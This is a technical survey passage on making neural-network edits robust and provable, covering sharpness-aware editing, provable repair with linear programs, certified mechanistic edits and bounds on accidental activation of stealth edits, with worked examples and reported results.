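$$\min_{\phi}\ \max_{\|\varepsilon\|_2\le\rho}\ \mathcal L(\phi+\varepsilon)$$

The inner maximization resembles an adversarial attack, but over nearby weights instead of nearby inputs. SAM approximates it with one step of length $\rho$ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, $\varepsilon^*\approx\rho\,\nabla\mathcal L/\|\nabla\mathcal L\|$. It then computes the gradient at the shifted weights and uses it to update the original ones. This should lead to a flat region of the loss, where small changes to the weights raise the loss only slightly.

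Nguyen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates*, apply SAM to a LoRA adapter that stores edits. Their method, CoRSA, also trains the model to prefer the new answer to the old one, and adjusts the gradients when this goal conflicts with learning the new answer. Let $m$ be the log-probability of the new answer minus that of the old one, and $\gamma$ its value after editing. If a later update changes the adapter by $d$, and the curvature of $m$ nearby is at most $\kappa$, the new answer stays ahead whenever

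$$\gamma>-\langle\nabla m,d\rangle+\frac{\kappa}{2}\|d\|^2.$$

Suppose the margin is 2, the update has length 1 and the slope term is zero. With $\kappa=1$, the right-hand side is 0.5, which is below the margin, so the edit is safe. With $\kappa=6$, it is 3, which exceeds the margin, so the guarantee fails, though the edit might still survive. CoRSA tries to increase $\gamma$ and reduce $\kappa$. It can't control the slope term, because nobody knows the direction of the next update.

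The experiments test whether edits survive as well as whether they generalize, but the only later changes they cover are further knowledge updates and adapter merging. In one test, Nguyen and colleagues trained an adapter on CounterFact edits and then continued with edits from MQuAKE. Another test used facts that change repeatedly, such as who is a company's chief executive. The table shows how much earlier knowledge Llama-3.1-8B lost. F-Learning unlearns the old fact before teaching the new one.

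| Method | CounterFact, then MQuAKE | Facts that change over time |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA | 35.74% | 55.28% |
| MEMIT | 52.86% | 61.38% |
| F-Learning | 29.13% | 46.13% |
| CoRSA | 23.55% | 27.46% |

CoRSA showed the least forgetting in both tests and also when the researchers merged separately trained CounterFact and MQuAKE adapters. Removing SAM lowered success on CounterFact paraphrases from 66.27% to 52.78%, but the researchers report no forgetting rates for that version, so it is unclear how much SAM reduces forgetting. The preference for new answers over old ones could account for much of the better retention.

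The results also provide little evidence about quantization, pruning or ordinary fine-tuning. SAM's search covers only the adapter, while those operations may change the model's own weights, and their changes may be much larger than the search radius of 0.05. Training with SAM also takes 1.8 to 2.5 times as long as standard LoRA training. A direct test would train adapters with and without SAM to the same edit success, apply the same fine-tuning and compression to both, and compare their flip ratios.

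## Can the robustness of an edit be proved?

Every test so far checks a limited number of inputs, so an edit can pass them all and fail on the next one. Provable editing looks for new weights together with a proof that they work on every input in a chosen region. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, state the problem as

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \|\theta'-\theta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x;\theta')\in Q\ \text{ for all }x\in P,$$

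where $\theta$ and $\theta'$ are the weights before and after the edit, $P$ is the region of inputs and $Q$ the set of allowed outputs. Linear inequalities describe both $P$ and $Q$.

For a photograph $x$ with correct label $l$, a tester can choose

$$P=\{x':\|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon\},\qquad Q=\{y:\ y_j<y_l\ \text{ for all }j\neq l\}.$$

$P$ is then the ball of slightly altered photographs that an adversarial attack would search, and $Q$ requires the right class to have the highest score. Any solution is locally robust at $x$, meaning that it classifies every photograph in the ball correctly.

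The constraint covers only whether the edit holds. The method accounts for the rest of the model through the distance $\|\theta'-\theta\|$, an imperfect substitute for locality that Zhu and colleagues also used in constrained fine-tuning.

### A repair with one input

Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the problem with a network small enough to solve by hand. It has one input and one output, and for inputs from 0 to 2 it computes

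$$N(x)=-\max(0,x)+\max(0,x-1).$$

The original network's output falls from 0 to −1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at −1. The repaired network must give an output between −0.8 and −0.4 for every $x$ in $[0.5,\,1.5]$. The original breaks this rule for every $x$ in that range above 0.8.

The difficulty is that a weight in such a network affects both the slope of the output and the point where a unit switches on. Changing the second unit from $\max(0,x-1)$ to $\max(0,2x-1)$ makes it steeper and moves its switching point from 1 to 0.5. In a larger network, changing a weight can therefore affect the output in a complicated way.

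Sotoudeh and Thakur give the network two copies of its weights, one to decide which units are on and the other to calculate the values. They call this a decoupled network, and it initially gives the same outputs as the original. A repair changes only the value copy, so each unit still switches on and off at the same inputs. If the repair also changes only one layer, the output at any given input depends linearly on the changes.

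The region $[0.5,\,1.5]$ contains two straight pieces of the output, which meet at $x=1$. A straight line stays between two limits if both its ends do, so it is enough to check the ends of each piece. These are the key points. Let $\Delta_2$ be the change to the first unit's weight, and $\Delta_3$ and $\Delta_4$ the changes to the second unit's weight and bias. ($\Delta_1$ belongs to a unit that is off throughout this region.) At the key points, the repaired network's outputs are

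$$\begin{aligned}
x=0.5:&\quad -0.5(1+\Delta_2)\\
x=1\text{, left piece}:&\quad -(1+\Delta_2)\\
x=1\text{, right piece}:&\quad -(1+\Delta_2)+(1+\Delta_3)+(\Delta_4-1)\\
x=1.5:&\quad -1.5(1+\Delta_2)+1.5(1+\Delta_3)+(\Delta_4-1)
\end{aligned}$$

and the conditions are that all four lie between −0.8 and −0.4. (The paper prints the left-piece condition twice, but its solution also satisfies the correct one.) The upper limit at 0.5 requires $\Delta_2\ge-0.2$, and the lower limit at 1 requires $\Delta_2\le-0.2$. So $\Delta_2$ must be exactly −0.2, and the other changes can be zero.

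| Key point | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| 1 (both pieces) | −1 | −0.8 |
| 1.5 | −1 | −0.7 |

If the lower limit were −0.79 instead of −0.8, no repair of this layer would exist, and the solver would report that. Fine-tuning can't show that no repair exists, because a run may fail only because the learning rate was wrong.

The point $x=1$ appears twice because a decoupled network can jump where two pieces meet. Sotoudeh and Thakur also repair the same network at just two inputs, requiring an output between −1 and −0.8 at 0.5 and between −0.2 and 0 at 1.5. Their smallest solution just meets both conditions, with outputs of −0.8 and −0.2. But its output is −1.6 just below $x=1$ and about −0.47 just above it, so a guarantee for two points evidently does little to constrain the outputs between them.

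The same reasoning works for many inputs if the network is piecewise linear. Each piece of the region is a polytope, a shape with flat sides, and its corners are the key points. The conditions at the corners form a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that standard software solves quickly.

However, the number of corners grows fast, because the expected number of pieces in an $n$-dimensional region grows roughly like $m^n$ in a network with $m$ units. Sotoudeh and Thakur can compute the pieces quickly for lines and, in medium-sized networks, for planes. A line is enough for some realistic repairs, such as classifying a handwritten digit correctly at every density of fog between a clear picture and a foggy one, but not for a ball around a photograph. Even a 32-by-32-pixel colour picture has 3,072 brightness values, so its ball alone has $2^{3072}$ corners.

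### Replacing corners with bounds

Tao and Thakur's method, PREPARED, avoids listing corners by calculating an upper and a lower bound for every unit in terms of the new weights. It requires the bounds on the final output to lie inside $Q$.

Suppose an input to the first edited layer lies between $a$ and $b$, and its weight $w$ is still unknown. The product $xw$ is largest at one of the two ends, so an upper bound $v$ only has to satisfy

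$$v\ge aw\quad\text{and}\quad v\ge bw.$$

Both conditions are linear in $w$. For a unit that computes $\max(0,z)$, an upper bound has to be at least 0 and at least the upper bound on $z$. For the lower bound, PREPARED multiplies the lower bound on $z$ by a fixed number between 0 and 1. In later layers, the incoming bounds depend on the edit, so multiplying them by unknown weights would not be linear. PREPARED therefore keeps the weights in those layers fixed and changes only the biases.

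The result is a single linear program whose size grows polynomially with the edited layers. Any solution to it satisfies the original constraint, but the program can exclude some valid repairs because its bounds can be too wide. In the repaired one-input network, the first unit lies between 0.4 and 1.2 and the second between 0 and 0.5. Combining these ranges puts the output between −1.2 and 0.1, although it really stays between −0.8 and −0.4. The combined range is too wide because the two units share an input and can't reach their extremes independently. A program that used these bounds would exclude the smallest repair and could only return a larger one. If it had no solution, a valid repair might still exist.

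*Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan and colleagues, 2026) addresses this weakness with symbolic bounds, which track how units depend on shared inputs. The repair makes a classifier treat similar people alike. The region around each person contains everyone who differs from them in a protected attribute, such as gender, and at most slightly in other attributes. Few regions defined by inequalities match what the people making the repair care about this closely. The networks are small binary classifiers, though.

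### What PREPARED achieved

Tao and Thakur first used problems from the 2022 edition of a competition for neural-network verifiers. In each of 423 cases, a network violated one stated property. PREPARED repaired all of them, taking at most 45 seconds each. Two baselines, which alternated an existing editing method with a verifier until a proof succeeded, repaired 185 and 117 within ten minutes. When a network had to satisfy all its properties at once, PREPARED succeeded in 62 of 66 cases. The competition provides no data for measuring accuracy, so these experiments did not measure damage to the rest of the network.

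The image experiments do measure damage. For each of two classifiers, Tao and Thakur picked 50 foggy pictures that the classifier got wrong, and required it to classify every point in a ball around each picture correctly. Certified accuracy is the share of ordinary test pictures for which a verifier can prove the same property.

| | CIFAR10, before | CIFAR10, after | TinyImageNet, before | TinyImageNet, after |
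|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radius $\epsilon$ | 0.5/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 | 1/255 |
| Foggy pictures with a proof | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Ordinary accuracy | 79.24% | 75.25% | 28.85% | 28.16% |
| Certified accuracy | 75.77% | 71.45% | 20.46% | 16.80% |
| Editing time | | 88 s | | 663 s |

Comparing certified accuracy before and after the edit shows whether the model became less robust in the worst case on its original task. On CIFAR10, certified accuracy fell by 4.3 points, but ordinary accuracy fell by 4.0, so nearly all of the loss reflects a general drop in accuracy. On TinyImageNet, certified accuracy fell by 3.7 points and ordinary accuracy by only 0.7. Subtracting the second change from the first, as $E$ does for shifted data, leaves a loss of 3 points. The edit therefore seems to have made that classifier more fragile on images unrelated to the edit, unless the edited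 network was just harder for the verifier to analyse.

The regions are tiny. Ordinary image files store brightness in steps of 1/255. The CIFAR10 radius is half a step, so the region around a picture contains no other picture that such a file could store. The TinyImageNet region lets each value change by up to one step, which is still far less than the change that denser or thinner fog would cause.

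Tao and Thakur had to test empirically whether the repair carried over to other fog levels. PREPARED got 189 of 200 variants right on CIFAR10 and 149 of 200 on TinyImageNet. Fine-tuning with a method designed for certified robustness was faster and got 200 and 192 right, but it reduced ordinary accuracy to 57.1% and 20.2%. So there is still a trade-off between generalization and locality, even when every edit comes with a proof.

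The third experiment used a 12-layer version of BERT, an older language model, trained to judge whether a sentence is positive or negative. Here the ball surrounds the sentence's embeddings. At a radius of 0.0001, PREPARED raised the number of sentences with a proof from 60 to all 66 in about 16 minutes, and accuracy fell from 84.07% to 83.52%. At 0.0005, it raised the number from 24 or 25 (the paper gives both numbers) to all 26, and accuracy fell to 82.42%. Both sets contain only sentences the verifier could handle, so PREPARED had very few proofs to add. The second edit lowered accuracy by 1.65 points and added proofs for only one or two sentences.

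### Proving that the rest of the model still works

PREPARED proves something about the edit and then tests the rest of the model. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) use proofs for both. They train small networks on two skills, edit out one, and prove over continuous regions of inputs that it is gone and that the other still works. The skills follow exact rules, such as modular addition, so the right answer is always known.

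Their largest model is a standard transformer with two layers and vectors of 64 numbers. The proof that the unwanted skill is gone holds for embedding changes of up to 0.0091, and the two proofs for the preserved skill hold up to 0.0079 and 0.0098. Attacks first succeeded at 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. The true limits lie between the proven values and those at which attacks succeeded, so the edit may be three to ten times more robust than the proofs show.

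In a smaller transformer that an exact solver could handle, the preserved skill was provably correct up to a radius of 0.034 before the edit but only 0.013 after it. An ordinary accuracy test would have shown no change, which makes this one of the clearest measurements of lost robustness in an edited model, though the model is a toy.

Uddin and colleagues also prove that no fixed, finite set of test inputs can certify that an edit has removed a skill, if the tester sees only the model's outputs. They construct an edited network that behaves correctly at every test point but keeps the old skill in a narrow spike between those points. Choosing each test based on earlier outputs doesn't help, as long as the choice involves no randomness. In one constructed example, an edit passed a grid of 40,401 tests, but a solver still found an input where the skill worked.

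Such gaps also arose unplanned. Among 160 trained networks with four or five inputs, three had edits that passed a full grid and 1,000 random tests but failed the proof. The researchers then drew two million random inputs and found no failure, from which they estimated that the failures occupied less than 1.5 millionths of the input space. Random testing can therefore show that failures are rare, which may be enough for an ordinary user, but it cannot rule out a rare failure that an attacker would look for.

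### Constraints on gradients

ProGrad, a later method from the developers of PREPARED, reaches current language models, but its guarantee is of a different kind. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), the constraint applies to the gradient of the output with respect to the input:

$$\min_{\theta'}\ \|\theta'-\theta\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x_i;\theta')\in Q_i\ \text{ for each listed input }x_i.$$

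The gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input. Researchers also use it to estimate which words or pixels mattered most to a prediction. For the listed inputs, ProGrad requires each unit to stay on or off as it was before the edit, which makes the gradient linear in the weights it edits. A linear program can then find the smallest change to those weights.

The language-model experiments use Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with film-review sentences whose sentiment the models had misclassified. For each sentence, Integrated Gradients scores how much each token contributed to the expected answer. ProGrad guarantees that these scores, rescaled from 0 to 1, are within 0.05 of a larger model's scores on 100 listed sentences, or within 0.1 on 200. It edits only the output head, the last matrix, which turns the model's final vector into a score for each token in the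 vocabulary.

The guarantee can hold even if the model misjudges the sentiment of those sentences, and it does not extend to any other sentence, including a paraphrase. Accuracy on separate reviews stayed near 60% for Llama and rose from 85.9% to about 88% for Qwen, but these are test results that the guarantee does not cover.

In one experiment on images, such a guarantee carried over poorly to similar inputs. Tao and Thakur edited a ResNet-152 so that its explanation maps for 1,000 noisy photographs matched target maps to within 0.05 at every pixel. On 4,000 similar photographs with different amounts of noise, only 42% of the pixels matched, even with the tolerance doubled to 0.1, compared with 33% before the edit.

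ProGrad can handle larger models partly because it works with single inputs. The unedited layers turn one sentence into one known vector, so the linear program only has to cover the layers after that. For a region of inputs, a verifier has to bound a set of vectors through every layer, and the bounds tend to widen with each one.

### Bounding accidental activation

A guarantee can also cover the opposite failure, in which an edit affects a prompt it should leave alone. *Stealth edits to large language models* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) proves a bound on this failure for edits that correct the answer to one specific prompt. Such an edit adds a detector unit that compares the model's internal vector at the end of a new prompt with the stored vector for the edited prompt. If the two are close enough, the edit supplies a new output. The paper shows that its analysis extends to GRACE,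 which works in much the same way.

The theorem assumes that the edited prompt is fixed, that the detector is linear with a threshold $\theta\ge0$ (here a number, not the weights), and that new prompts are random draws from some distribution. Let $D$ be the resulting distribution of internal vectors. The probability that a new prompt activates the edit is then at most

$$2^{-\frac12\left(1+n(D,\,2\theta(\theta-2))\right)},\qquad n(D,\delta)=-1-\log_2\Pr\big(\langle x-y,\,y\rangle\ge\delta\big),$$

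where $x$ and $y$ are two independent draws from $D$. The quantity $n$ is the intrinsic dimension. It is high if two random prompts rarely have similar vectors. For points spread evenly through a $d$-dimensional ball, $n(D,0)$ equals $d$. In language models it is usually much lower than the length of the vectors, because real prompts fill only a small part of the available space.

The bound comes from comparing two random prompts. The model scales its vectors to length 1, and the detector responds to those within a certain angle of the stored vector. If a random prompt activates the detector with probability $p$, two independent prompts both activate it with probability $p^2$. When both do, their vectors lie within twice that angle of each other. So $p^2$ can't exceed the probability $q$ that the vectors of two random prompts are that close, and $p\le\sqrt q$. The formula is $\sqrt q$ written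 in terms of $n$. With the threshold of 0.005 that Sutton and colleagues used, the angle is about 5.7 degrees and twice the angle is about 11.5 degrees.

An intrinsic dimension of 5 gives a bound of 12.5%, 19 gives about 0.1%, and 39 gives about one in a million. Measured rates were lower than the bound. Sutton and colleagues made 1,000 corrections from each of two datasets, one at a time, in Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba, which has a different architecture. In the middle and later layers, virtually no other prompt in the dataset activated the detector. Early layers had a lower intrinsic dimension and so a weaker guarantee, which means that measuring intrinsic dimension can help in choosing where to put an edit.

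The bound has several limits in practice:

- It applies to one detector. For 4,000 edits, the simplest safe estimate adds up 4,000 bounds, and keeping the total below 1% would take an intrinsic dimension of about 36.
- It depends on the distribution of prompts. If users mostly ask about basketball, their prompts will be more alike than random sentences from Wikipedia, and a bound estimated from Wikipedia may be too low.
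- Testers have to estimate $q$ from a sample. A sample of 20,000 prompts has about 200 million pairs, so it cannot support a bound much below one in 14,000.
- It covers only activation. Writing the detector into an existing layer overwrites one of the layer's units, which slightly changes other outputs even if the detector never responds. Adding a separate block for the edits avoids this.

High selectivity also limits generalization. These edits are meant to change the answer to a single prompt, so a paraphrase will often fall outside the detector's angle. The theorem guarantees locality for an editor whose edits generalize little. It doesn't cover ROME or MEMIT, which have no detector and apply part of the edit to almost every key.

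### Paraphrases, other inputs and larger models

For language models, the most serious gap in the proofs is their coverage of different wordings. Nobody has an agreed way to bound a change in meaning, so the proofs use balls around embeddings instead. In the two-layer transformer of Uddin and colleagues, replacing one token with its nearest alternative moves the embedding by 2.94, about 324 times the radius within which they proved that the skill was removed. If distances in larger models are at all similar, a ball around "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" contains no other sentence, let alone "What is Michael Jordan's sport?" Someone could add a separate ball for each known paraphrase, but the proof would still not cover paraphrases nobody thought of.

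Uddin and colleagues covered every possible sequence of tokens in their smaller transformers, which is feasible when the vocabulary is tiny and the inputs are a few tokens long. The exact solver succeeded with vectors of 8 numbers and sequences of 6 tokens, but with vectors of 16 numbers and sequences of 8 tokens it had not finished after 30 minutes. By comparison, Llama 3 8B uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

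A provable edit gives no guarantee outside $P$. One remedy is to add constraints on behaviour that should stay the same. *WARP* (2026) does this for transformer text classifiers by requiring correct predictions on the examples under repair and unchanged predictions on a second list of examples. Both guarantees cover only the listed examples, so measured side effects remain the main evidence about other inputs.

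Methods for larger models usually give weaker guarantees or run out of time. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) produces machine-checkable certificates for real language models, including TinyLlama, but the certificates limit the error only on the prompts evaluated. *RepTran* (2026) reports that a linear programming repair method for vision transformers ran out of time on five of nine TinyImageNet problems, though it was changing just one feed-forward block.

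A proof also applies only to one exact set of weights. Fine-tuning, pruning or 4-bit storage produces a different network, so the proof has to be redone. Rounding during a calculation also matters slightly, because most proofs assume exact arithmetic. Uddin and colleagues allow for this by proving some of their claims with a margin between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-6}$. That is ample for rounding errors of about $10^{-13}$, but 4-bit storage can change a weight by several hundredths.
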